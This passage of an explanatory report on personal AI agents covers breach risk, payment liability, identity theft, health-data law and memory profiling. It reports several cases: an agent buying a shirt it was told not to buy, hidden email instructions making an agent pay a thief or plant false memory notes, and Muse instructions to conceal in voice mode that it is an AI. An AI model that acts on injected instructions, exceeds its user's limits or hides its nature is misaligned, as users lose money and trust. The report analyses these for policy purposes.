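Simple arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 5 million people, about half of Muse's reported users, keep their data in one shared store. Each year there is a 1% chance that a thief takes everything. On average, the store loses

5,000,000 × 0.01 = 50,000 records a year,

where a record is one person's complete data. Now suppose that each of the 5 million people has a separate store with its own 1% chance of a breach. The average loss is again 50,000 records a year, and Ruth's own risk is 1% in both cases.

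If the separate breaches are independent, there are between 49,300 and 50,700 of them in almost every year. The shared store instead has a 1% chance each year of losing all 5 million records at once, and otherwise loses none. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

The table also includes 100 stores with 50,000 people each, and a shared store with a much lower chance of a breach.

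| Arrangement | Average records lost per year | Chance of losing none in a year | Chance of losing all 5 million in a year | Ruth's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store, 1% risk | 50,000 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 stores, 1% risk each | 50,000 | 37% | practically zero | 1% |
| 5 million stores, 1% risk each | 50,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 1% |
| One store, 0.1% risk | 5,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

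The averages don't include some of the harm of a total breach. Banks and clinics would have to replace the credentials of millions of customers in the same week. A thief with everybody's mail could also combine Ruth's records with those of her sister, her employer and her doctor, and learn things that no single mailbox contains.

Mass breaches have some advantages for the victims. Thieves cannot defraud 5 million people at once, so many victims may never lose any money. A breach of that size is also likely to become public, which gives people time to change their passwords, whereas someone who breaks into a single home computer may go unnoticed for years.

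A large store of personal data also attracts more capable attackers. Meta's top award for reporting a flaw is $300,000, or three cents for each of Muse's 10 million users. A criminal who could exploit a flaw against even a small share of those users might earn more by keeping it secret than by reporting it, although reporting is legal and the payment is more certain. The risk of a breach therefore probably rises as the store grows, unless the operator's security spending keeps up.

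### How much safer a professional host must be

A professional host may well be much less likely to be breached than a household. Ruth, for example, has a full-time job and has never updated her router. A host can employ specialists, watch for intruders around the clock, and fix a flaw before most people have heard of it. Meta had several security teams working nights and weekends on the escapes.

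If the host's yearly risk is 0.1% and the household's is 1%, the shared store loses a tenth as many records on average, and Ruth is ten times safer. On those figures, separate stores are preferable only if a record lost in a mass breach does more than ten times as much harm as one lost on its own. That seems unlikely for card numbers, which banks can replace, but more plausible for private letters and medical records, particularly if a foreign intelligence service takes them and could search them for people to blackmail.

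Nobody outside Meta can say whether the real figure is 0.1%, and Meta may not know either. No total breach of Muse is known from its first three months, but this is very weak evidence, because even a yearly risk of 10% would leave about a 97% chance of no breach in that time. The hurried repairs before the launch suggest that Meta takes escapes seriously, but also that it was willing to launch before the work was finished.

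Muse's virtual machines offer a middle option between one huge store and 5 million home computers. They try to combine professional hosting with a separate store for each user. If the separation holds, an attacker who hijacks Ruth's agent gets only her data. But the machines share servers, KVM and administrators, so their failures are not independent. If a server ran 100 users' machines, an escape from one machine could expose all 100 people, and a route from there into Meta's central systems could expose far more.

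An operator can limit this danger by giving groups of servers separate keys and administrators and by installing updates on one group at a time, so that a faulty update does not reach everyone at once. Urgent security fixes are an exception, because groups still waiting for them remain open to attack. Meta's planned Confidential VM would also mean that an intruder on the server could read much less data.

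## Payment, identity and health access: what each exposes and who bears the loss

The harm a mistake or leak does to Ruth depends on what her agent can access. It can make payments, it holds her passwords and identity documents, and it has read the family's medical letters. A bank can often refund stolen money, but Sam's diagnosis can't be made private again once a stranger has seen it. US law has detailed rules on lost payments. It has separate remedies for identity theft, which victims mostly have to pursue themselves. The main US health privacy law usually stops applying once a patient sends records to an app.

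### Card numbers, tokens and mandates

If Ruth stores her card number with her agent, the agent can spend up to the card's limit in any shop that accepts it. Anybody who copies the number can do the same until the bank cancels the card.

A safer option is a payment token, a substitute card number that the card network issues and links to the real card. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, pays with such tokens. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). The network then issues a token with its own security code and expiry date. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy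 to use’*).

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes the product as the first wallet that both hides card details from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. Link already kept the real card number from Muse in September, so the check is probably the new part. It is a good safeguard because a hijacked agent can't supply Ruth's fingerprint.

Networks can further restrict a token by tying it to one agent. Visa does this for OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, so a copied token should be useless to another program. Under the plan the two companies announced in June, users could also set spending caps and restrict which shops the agent pays (Axios, *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, 2026).

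A $900 spending cap prevents a $2,000 mistake, but the shop and the bank can't tell from it whether Ruth wanted a sofa or a holiday. They can tell from a signed mandate, which is a digital statement of what the agent may buy. The shop and the payment companies can check the mandate, and it works alongside a card or token.

| | Stored card number | Limited payment token | Signed mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
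| What the agent can buy | Anything up to the card's limit | Anything within the token's limits | Only orders that meet the signed conditions |
| What a thief can do with a copy | Shop until the bank cancels the card | Very little, if the network ties it to one agent or purchase | Nothing without the agent's secret key |
| What it shows in a dispute | Somebody used the card details | The network approved this payment | What the user signed and what the shop offered |

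### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses two linked mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the direct mode, the user approves the finished order. In the autonomous mode, the user signs a set of conditions and the agent completes the purchase later.

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to book a lakeside cottage for the family's week away in August, for up to $900. In the autonomous mode, the purchase goes like this:

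1. The agent turns her request into two "open" mandates. They contain conditions, such as the dates and the maximum price, and a public key that others can use to check the agent's signature.
2. A screen run by ordinary software, rather than a language model, shows Ruth the conditions. She signs them.
3. The agent chooses a cottage, and the owner's booking system sends back a signed order with the price and terms.
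4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for that order and signs them with its secret key. They contain a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents. If anybody alters the order, the code no longer matches.
5. The company that supplies Ruth's payment credential compares the payment mandate with her conditions. If everything fits, it releases the credential.
6. The booking system checks the order in the same way. Its payment processor confirms that the credential is meant for this order and takes the money.
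7. The booking system and the processor issue signed receipts.

The checks in steps 5 and 6 must run in ordinary code, so that a cleverly worded message cannot override a refusal. If a hostile email gets the agent to try to buy gift cards, the mandates won't match and the payment will fail. A thief could still advertise a fake cottage that meets all of Ruth's conditions.

The specification limits repeat purchases by forbidding an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. This is a weak point because the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. Payment companies should keep their own list of used mandates.

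The protocol also cannot correct a misunderstanding in step 1. Suppose the family is away from 7 to 14 August, but the agent misreads the calendar and writes 14 to 21. Ruth is between meetings and signs without noticing. Every later check succeeds, and she has paid $900 for the wrong week. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that a signature on a mandate can prove what somebody authorised, but not that the agent understood their preferences or acted in their interest. AP2's mandates and receipts would give Ruth good evidence of what she signed, but the specification leaves open how to settle the dispute.

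An agent that pays without a mandate leaves weaker evidence. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access token that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid token and has no reason to refuse, because only the agent's operator has a record of the instruction not to buy.

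In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also require the government's standards institute to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. But Fortune points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the shop's order and the payment.

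### The $900 mistake

Ruth notices the wrong dates in June, and the cottage owner refuses a refund because the booking is non-refundable. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets automated programs form a binding contract even if no person looked at it. The owner is also ready to provide exactly what the agent ordered.

If the agent paid by debit card or straight from Ruth's bank account, the relevant federal rule is Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It requires banks to correct certain errors, including unauthorised and incorrect transfers, according to the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026). Neither category fits this payment well. The transfer was not incorrect, because the bank sent the right amount to the right payee. A transfer is unauthorised only if somebody other than Ruth initiated it without actual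 authority and she received no benefit from it, but Ruth signed the conditions and now has a valid booking.

A credit card gives her somewhat better protection. Under the Truth in Lending Act, she can dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This would help if the cottage did not exist, but not if it was real and booked for the wrong week. Federal law doesn't give debit-card users a right to dispute the quality or delivery of a purchase, although the card networks' own rules often do. The difference came up at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

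Ruth can only rely on the owner's goodwill or bring a claim against the operator. ChatGPT Wallet keeps a card's existing protections, but Wagman notes that these were designed for other failures and do not clearly settle who should pay for an agent's bad judgement. A claim against the operator depends largely on its terms of service, which software companies commonly use to limit what they owe.

### What counts as furnishing an access device

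Ruth would seem to have a better case if the agent had disobeyed her. Suppose she gave it her online banking password and told it to pay only a $200 deposit, but it paid the full $900, which she never agreed to.

An exception in Regulation E probably defeats her claim. Under section 1005.2(m), a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer furnished the person who made it with the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The same wording appears under an older section number in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. PART 205*. Under the official comments, in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a consumer who gives a family member or co-worker the device and authority to make transfers is liable for the whole amount if that person exceeds the authority.

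The exception was written with people in mind, so each of its terms needs testing against an agent.

The CFPB, the federal bureau that oversees Regulation E, defines an **access device** as "a card, code, or other means of access" that the consumer may use to initiate transfers. A password or card number clearly fits. An access token that a bank issues to the operator fits less well because Ruth cannot use it herself, and the same is true of a card number that a wallet company creates for one purchase by an agent.

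Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the agent's operator qualifies but the software does not. Ruth's password is stored on the operator's computers even if the language model never receives it, so a bank can argue that she furnished it to the company. A court might instead treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, in which case Ruth initiated the transfer herself. Either way, she bears the loss from a mistake.

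The exception depends only on whether Ruth "furnished" (handed over) the device, but the official comment also mentions granting authority to make transfers. The difference matters if she gave the agent her password only to check her balance, because her bank could rely on the exception's wording and she could rely on the comment. A read-only connector would avoid this dispute because the bank would refuse the transfer.

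Goodwin, another law firm, treats the dispute between user and bank as largely settled in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). In its view, someone who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedures or had notice that the permission was withdrawn. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says existing rules have an "uncertain application" to agents' payments. Goodwin is probably right about passwords. The answer for tokens is less certain, and banks have an interest in getting Congress to resolve it before a court does.

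Disconnecting the agent in its own settings does not notify Ruth's bank. She should also tell the bank that the operator may no longer make transfers, so that any later payment counts as unauthorised.

### The $900 theft

Now suppose a thief breaks into the operator's computers, copies Ruth's banking password and sends himself $900. The transfer is unauthorised because Ruth gave her password to the operator, not to the thief. She normally loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 if the transfer happens more than two business days after she learns of the theft and she still hasn't told the bank. If she does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, her losses from later transfers that prompt notice would have prevented have no limit.

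The bank must also meet conditions before it can charge her even the $50. For example, it must have told her about her liability and whom to contact, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. It generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 calendar days if it credits her account in the meantime. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* traces these rules to the arrival of cards and other electronic devices that thieves could steal. Regulators deliberately made banks responsible for the losses.

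The rules are much harder to apply to prompt injection. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the agent send the $900, and the thief never sees the password. Ruth can argue that the thief initiated the transfer without authority and with no benefit to her. The bank can reply that the transfer came from the operator, to which she gave the password. The official comments treat a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud, but this thief never obtained the password.

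Perhaps the closest comparison is a babysitter to whom Ruth has lent a debit card. If a con artist talked the babysitter into paying $900 to a fake charity, the bank could say that the babysitter made the payment and had the card with Ruth's consent. An agent is easier to fool than most babysitters, and Ruth is less likely to notice. Those are good reasons to change the rule, but they don't determine how a court would read the current one.

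If the agent pays a fake shop by credit card, Ruth may not need to resolve any of this, because she can dispute the charge for non-delivery.

| What happened to the $900 | Debit card or bank account | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent booked the wrong week | Ruth probably bears it | Ruth probably bears it |
| A thief used stolen details | Ruth loses at most $50 if she reports promptly | Ruth loses at most $50 |
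| A hidden instruction made the agent pay a thief | Unclear | Ruth probably gets it back if she paid for goods that never came |
| The agent paid after Ruth told the bank or card issuer to stop accepting its payments | The bank should refund it | The card issuer should refund it |

A credit card is the best payment method for Ruth to give her agent, ideally through a token with a low spending cap. A thief who gets into her bank account takes money she needs for rent, and she may be without it until the bank finishes investigating.

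### Who should pay for an agent's mistakes

According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney told the November panel that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman is less definite. The fault might lie with a user who gave an ambiguous instruction, an operator whose model misinterpreted it, or a shop whose own agent got the buyer's agent to accept worse terms. Wagman suggests asking which party could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar with chip cards, making whichever party had not adopted chips pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud.

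On that test, the operator should pay for most misreadings. Only the operator can retrain the model or make the confirmation screen clearer, and the bank sees little besides an amount and a payee. The cost would probably be bearable. At Muse's average of just over $200 per order, fully refunding one mistaken order in 1,000 would cost about 20 cents for each order placed. Some users would surely blame the agent when they had changed their minds. Signed mandates would help the operator spot such claims, which gives it a reason to adopt them.

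A company that runs a wallet for agents may already be legally required to investigate payment errors itself. Financial institutions have this duty, and the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021) include in that category any company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. In ChatGPT Wallet, though, the card networks issue the tokens. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputed payments, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 added duties for agent platforms but no separate dispute rules for agents' purchases.

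The operator's own income can also affect what the agent buys. Meta's fee on sales through Muse, for example, might be higher for a more expensive cottage. Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for agents, modelled on the rules for brokers and financial advisers, with disclosure of any payment that influences a choice. So far, OpenAI does not take a cut of Wallet purchases. Constantin reports that the company expects users to hand over purchases entirely at some point, within limits they set. Ruth would then no longer see each order before paying, and would have to trust the agent's reasons for choosing it.

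### British and European rules

In the UK and the EU, liability depends mainly on whether the payer consented to the payment. If they did not, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and the customer bears at most £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU. Customers who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence can lose this protection. The rules have no direct counterpart to the US exception for furnished access devices, so a customer whose agent exceeded its instructions can more easily argue that they did not consent. But customers must keep their credentials safe, and a bank might argue that pasting a password into an agent breaches that duty.

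Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most consumers up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into sending a domestic bank transfer. The scheme is designed for cases in which the fraudster deceives a person, and it isn't clear whether it also covers deceiving that person's AI agent.

None of these rules would clearly entitle the consumer to a refund for the wrong week at the cottage. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would address agents directly. According to Chargeflow, Article 26 covers contracts that AI agents conclude for consumers, and would require disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agent. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the rules would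 apply a year after the law enters into force, but that Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

### Account takeover and impersonation

Ruth's agent has access to her mailbox, logins and insurance card, which other people also use to check who she is. Her old emails may include a passport scan from a holiday booking and a tax return with the Social Security numbers of everyone listed on it.

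In an account takeover, a thief signs in as Ruth and locks her out by changing the password and the recovery address. Regulation E covers money that the thief moves out of her bank account. No comparable rule covers her mailbox or 14 years of family photographs, so she depends on each company's support staff to get them back. If they restore the account quickly, most of the damage can be repaired, but the thief may keep a copy of everything.

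Impersonation can harm people who have never used an agent. Suppose an attacker controls Ruth's agent and has it email her sister from Ruth's real address. The message mentions Ruth's divorce, says her card has stopped working and asks for $900. The sister sends the money from her own account. Because she initiated the transfer herself, her bank can refuse to refund it under Regulation E. She didn't choose the agent and could not have seen its permissions. The UK's reimbursement scheme would probably cover her.

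Companies face the opposite problem of telling Ruth's real agent from an impostor. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI asks websites to recognise Web Bot Auth, a way for programs to sign their requests. The signature can show that a request comes from OpenAI's agents, but not that Ruth wanted this purchase. Fortune adds that a shop may recognise the operator but not the particular agent, and that the payment service may label the same customer differently.

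United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them, according to Constantin. Blocking protects customers' accounts only from agents that identify themselves, and an agent that signs in with Ruth's password may not identify itself.

### Why an identity number is harder to replace than a card

If somebody steals Ruth's card number, the bank cancels the card and sends another. The old number stops working within minutes, and the bank usually covers the loss.

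A Social Security number is meant to last for life, because employers, lenders and the tax authority use it to recognise the same person across decades. The Social Security Administration assigns a new one only in limited cases, such as when a victim has tried everything else and the misuse continues. Even then, the old number remains on record, and the new one has no credit history, which can make it hard to get a loan. Victims cannot change their date of birth or their mother's maiden name at all.

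A thief who has Ruth's number, birth date and address can apply for credit in her name, or file a false tax return and collect the refund. A passport scan helps the thief get past companies that verify new customers by photograph. Ruth can replace the passport, but the scan still shows her face and a document that looks genuine. Sam's number is even more useful to a thief, because a child has no reason to check a credit record, so the fraud could go on until he applies for his first loan.

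Ruth doesn't generally owe a debt that a thief ran up in her name, but she has to prove that she didn't take it out. Several federal rules help:

- She can freeze her credit file for free at each of the three large credit bureaus, which stops most lenders from opening new accounts. She can do the same for Sam.
- If she files an identity theft report and proves who she is, a bureau must block the fraudulent debts from her file within four business days.
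- The tax authority can give her a PIN, without which nobody can file an electronic return under her number.

She has to arrange each of these herself, and none of them compensates her for the time. A freeze also doesn't stop somebody from using her number to get a job or medical treatment. Leaking a Social Security number, as agents did in the tests by Guo and colleagues, therefore does more lasting harm than leaking a card number.

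### Health records in consumer assistants

OpenAI added a health section to ChatGPT in January 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reports that users could upload medical records and connect Apple Health, MyFitnessPal and other fitness apps. OpenAI promised to keep this information apart from other chats and not to train its models on it. It now lists Apple Health, One Medical, Function Health and supported US provider portals, where patients see their test results and appointments, as possible connections.

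Another company, b.well, fetches the medical records from the clinics. OpenAI says users can withdraw access at any time. Apps connected to Health require separate permission and must collect only the minimum data they need. According to an OpenAI help page, disconnecting medical records in an earlier version of the feature also caused b.well to delete its copy.

The security company Paubox notes that b.well also supplies the health products of Google, Samsung and Perplexity. A patient who switches assistants may therefore still have their records pass through the same intermediary. Anthropic has entered the same market, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

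A personal agent can get at health data without any of these connections. Ruth's agent found Sam's referral letter in her mailbox and signs in to the clinic's website with her password. OpenAI's promises about Health cover information in Health, and a letter that a dot finds in somebody's email doesn't come through Health. An agent can also work out a condition from pharmacy receipts and appointment times.

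An agent or a hijacker with the clinic password can cancel Sam's appointments, and might also be able to order a repeat prescription or message his doctor in Ruth's name. A cancelled appointment is easy to rebook if the wait is short, but harder to replace if Sam has waited four months for it.

Someone who steals Sam's insurance card could use it to get treatment under his name. The insurer might then pay for the thief's operation, and the thief's medical details could end up in Sam's file. An entry saying that he has taken penicillin without trouble would be dangerous if he is allergic to it. Ruth has a legal right to ask the clinic to correct his record, but she would first have to find out about the entry.

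No refund or correction undoes a disclosure. If the referral letter reaches Ruth's employer or a neighbour, they know what it says.

### Where HIPAA stops

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), applies only to certain organisations, mainly healthcare providers and health insurers, and to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patients' data for them. People often assume, wrongly, that it protects medical information wherever it goes.

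When the clinic sends Sam's referral letter to a hospital, both have to follow HIPAA. Ruth also has a right to a copy because she is Sam's parent, and she can do what she likes with it. If she sends it to an assistant she chose herself, HIPAA covers neither her nor the operator, so it doesn't protect the copy on the operator's computers, even though it still protects the clinic's original.

If the clinic hired the operator to run an appointment assistant for its patients, the operator would instead be a business associate, because it would handle the letter on the clinic's behalf. Patients use ChatGPT Health on their own behalf, and JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* confirms that OpenAI is neither a covered organisation nor a business associate for that service.

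Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called this loss of protection "dangerous". EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), which quotes a Startup Fortune article, also includes the claim that only OpenAI's terms then govern the data, and that no federal constraint like HIPAA's would stop the company from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser.

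The first part of the criticism is right, but the second leaves out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises, and it enforces a rule for health apps that HIPAA doesn't cover.

### What the FTC and the states add

The Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies that offer personal health records and are not covered by HIPAA. Such a record must be able to draw information from several sources and be managed mainly for the individual. ChatGPT Health seems to fit, since it combines clinics' records with data from a phone. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected and the FTC within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more residents of a state, it must also notify the local media.

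A breach under this rule includes any disclosure that the user didn't authorise, even if no hacker was involved. The FTC made this explicit in changes that took effect in July 2024, but it had already applied the rule this way to GoodRx, a company that offers discounts on prescription drugs. GoodRx had shared users' health information with Facebook and Google for advertising without telling the users, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A company that sold diagnoses from its AI assistant to advertisers without telling users would run the same risk.

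The rule is less certain to cover a general agent such as Muse or a dot. An operator could argue that a program for paying bills and booking cottages is not a health record, even though Sam's letter is in its memory. The rule deals mainly with notification. It doesn't limit what an app may collect, and it gives Ruth no compensation.

State laws fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects health data beyond what it needs for the service the person asked for, and a separate signed authorisation before anyone sells the data. People can have their data deleted, including copies the company passed on, and they can sue. Nevada has a similar law without the right to sue. California's medical privacy law treats companies that offer software for storing medical information as healthcare providers.

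b.well's *The Higher Floor* goes so far as to argue that patients gain protection when their records leave HIPAA, because the FTC and the privacy laws of 23 states together offer more. The company earns its money by moving records out of clinics, so it has a clear interest in this conclusion. It does have a point about some rights. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have a record deleted, and they cannot sue under it.

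But only 23 states have such laws, so these protections depend on where a patient lives, while HIPAA's limits on what a clinic may disclose apply nationwide. If Ruth lives in Washington, she can demand that the operator delete Sam's letter and sue if it refuses. In a state without such a law, she has to rely mostly on the company's promises and on the FTC to enforce them.

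## How an agent's memory profiles users and the people around them

Even if the operator deletes Sam's referral letter, the agent may keep its own notes on his illness. Such notes build up in its memory into a profile, an organised record of what somebody disclosed about a person and what the agent inferred. Ruth's agent has a profile of her and may also have profiles of Daniel, Sam, her sister and anybody else who appears in her mail.

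### From emails to a profile

A language model can work on only a limited amount of text at once, and Ruth's mailbox since 2012 is far too long. The agent's software therefore has to condense it. Products differ in the details, but the process usually goes roughly like this:

1. The software collects new material, such as a conversation with Ruth, a letter from her sister or a week of card payments.
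2. A language model reads the material and writes short notes on whatever seems worth keeping. From the sister's four-page letter, it might keep "separated in May, looking for a flat, worried about money".
3. The model merges these notes with older ones. If Daniel's night shift moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, it replaces the old day.
4. The software files the result, often with one page for each person or topic.
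5. When a new task starts, the software searches the files for relevant notes and adds them to the text that the model works from.

Many systems search by meaning instead of by exact words. They turn each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. If Ruth asks for help with a birthday dinner, the search can find a note about a guest's nut allergy, even if the note doesn't mention birthdays or dinners.

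Summarising and merging make the information much easier to use. Somebody who broke into Ruth's mailbox might need days to piece together her sister's divorce from hundreds of emails, but could learn the same things in half a minute from a page about the sister.

Merging notes also introduces mistakes. Suppose Ruth's colleague Daniel is getting treatment for a drinking problem. If the model confuses him with her husband when it merges its notes, her husband's page will list the drinking problem. In later tasks the agent sees the note but not the email behind it, so it has nothing to check the note against. Storing the source and date with every note would make such errors easier to find.

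An attacker can also plant false notes through prompt injection, and Microsoft (2026) warns that users are less alert by the time such notes take effect.

Chatbots built profiles of this kind before personal agents existed. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, showed that paying ChatGPT users could get the chatbot to print its summary of their past chats. The summary had headings such as "Helpful User Insights", and one entry described a user who "sometimes adopts a lighthearted or theatrical approach", which ChatGPT had inferred from the way the user wrote.

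### What TIME found in Muse's instructions

The most detailed public account of an agent's profiles is TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which analyses Muse's internal instructions. Muse updates its pages on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read every hour, and analyses the day's conversations every night. The pages record how the user met each contact, which interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within the user's social group.

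Some of this information is useful for ordinary tasks, as in Meta's (2026) example of a dinner party. An agent that knows which two guests have fallen out can seat them apart. But it keeps the note about the quarrel after the party, when the note no longer serves that purpose.

Muse also has to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". If Ruth looks up rents near her sister's new flat and asks how Sam would change schools, Muse might note that she wants to move, though she may not have told Daniel or even decided to.

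The instructions also cover which nudges get a user to act. TIME quotes an example from one of Muse's prompts: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". The example doesn't describe a known user, but it shows what kind of record Meta wants. Such a note could help Ruth remember a bill, but it would also help anyone who wanted to sell her something late at night.

Muse's manner probably encourages people to tell it more. Muse has instructions to "strengthen your relationship" with users by adapting how it talks and picking up on inside jokes, and they include the line "You are becoming someone". In voice mode, Muse must never call itself "AI" and should avoid mentioning that it isn't human. People tend to tell a friend more than they would write on a form, and what they tell Muse can go into its profile of them.

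The profile doesn't have to start empty, because Muse can connect to a user's Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta says on a help page for its chatbot, Meta AI, that it personalises answers using a person's age, gender and interests, and that it infers those interests partly from the posts and ads they look at. The page doesn't cover Muse, but Meta evidently has such data on many people before they first use an agent.

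A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings and said that Muse remembers what matters to users, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can help them. That description fits a dinner guest's allergy fairly well, because Ruth would mention it to the agent herself, but it fits her sister's letters poorly. Ruth chose to connect her mailbox without going through 14 years of mail to decide what to share about each person.

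TIME's evidence is about what Meta designed Muse to do. It doesn't establish how thoroughly Muse follows the instructions, how long a typical contact's page is, or how much of that page is true.

### Open files

Muse users can read these pages. They can open the files containing the instructions and notes in Muse's file browser, and Muse will export a copy on request. David Singleton of Meta wrote that the company wants people to see what Muse writes as it works out how to serve them better.

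Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the memory feature for Microsoft's Bing. Parakhin's team first planned to let users see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after finding that users were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". This avoided upsetting users, but it also stopped them from correcting false entries, which they would have good reason to object to.

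Meta chose the better policy by keeping the files open to users, though TIME doubts that most Muse users know about them. Anyone else who gets into the account can read them too. For example, Daniel might be able to read a page about his marriage if he picked up Ruth's unlocked phone.

### Combining clues

Inferred data are facts that nobody disclosed and that an agent worked out from other data. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that agents are well placed to infer such facts because they see data from many parts of life. An agent could discover a person's physical illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it collected for unrelated tasks.

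A few examples show how this might work:

- **Debt:** emails about late fees, a cancelled holiday and card payments that shrink towards the end of each month
- **Immigration status:** a fee paid to a government office, a calendar entry for a lawyer, and a message asking whether it is safe to travel abroad
- **Cognitive decline:** the same groceries ordered twice in one week, missed appointments, and a question the user asks the agent every morning

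The arithmetic explains why access to several accounts matters so much. Suppose 1% of people have a certain illness, so the odds that a given user has it are 1 to 99. The agent has three clues:

- a pharmacy purchase that is 5 times as common among people with the illness as among others
- a two-hour appointment every fortnight, which is 8 times as common
- messages about feeling sick, which are 4 times as common

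Each clue multiplies the odds. The purchase alone raises them to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. The appointment alone gives about 7%, and the messages about 4%. If the clues are independent, all three together give

1 × 5 × 8 × 4 = 160 to 99,

or a probability of about 62%. The pharmacy, the calendar company and the messaging service each have one clue and can conclude very little. An agent connected to all three can make a good guess.

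The agent's conclusion is still a guess, since even on these figures 38 of every 100 users with this pattern don't have the illness. The true number of false alarms would probably be higher, because such clues tend to appear together for other reasons, such as pregnancy. If the agent then writes "is being treated for cancer" in its notes, it will treat the guess as a fact in later tasks. Agents should record how certain a conclusion is and what it was based on.

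The brief argues that such inferences are possible but doesn't measure them. A 2016 Stanford study by Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell gives some support. It used phone records from more than 800 volunteers, which listed calls and texts but not their content. One volunteer had called cardiologists, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred a heart rhythm disorder and confirmed it from public information. An agent that reads the messages themselves has to infer much less.

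### How accurate the guesses are

In the best-known test of language models at this task, from 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked models to guess eight attributes, including age, income, location and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. A model might infer that a user lives in Melbourne, for example, from a remark about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions that is associated with the city.

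People read the Reddit users' comments, with the help of search engines, and labelled the attributes they felt able to judge. The researchers did not check these labels with the users, so the 85% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human investigator on people who had given something away. The figure would be lower for people who reveal nothing. But the models did the work at about a hundredth of the cost and in a small fraction of the time. An agent can do similar work on each of Ruth's contacts as part of an hourly update, even though nobody would hire an investigator to study them all.

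Photographs can also reveal personal information. In 2024, Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues tested models on ordinary pictures people had posted online, mostly of things other than themselves. The best model inferred the posters' personal attributes with up to 77.6% accuracy.

Models did much worse at judging character. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate personality traits from Facebook posts and compared the results with questionnaires the users had filled in. The average correlation was 0.29, so the estimates accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's questionnaire scores. An agent's note that Ruth's sister is "anxious and unreliable" therefore deserves much less trust than a note of where she lives.

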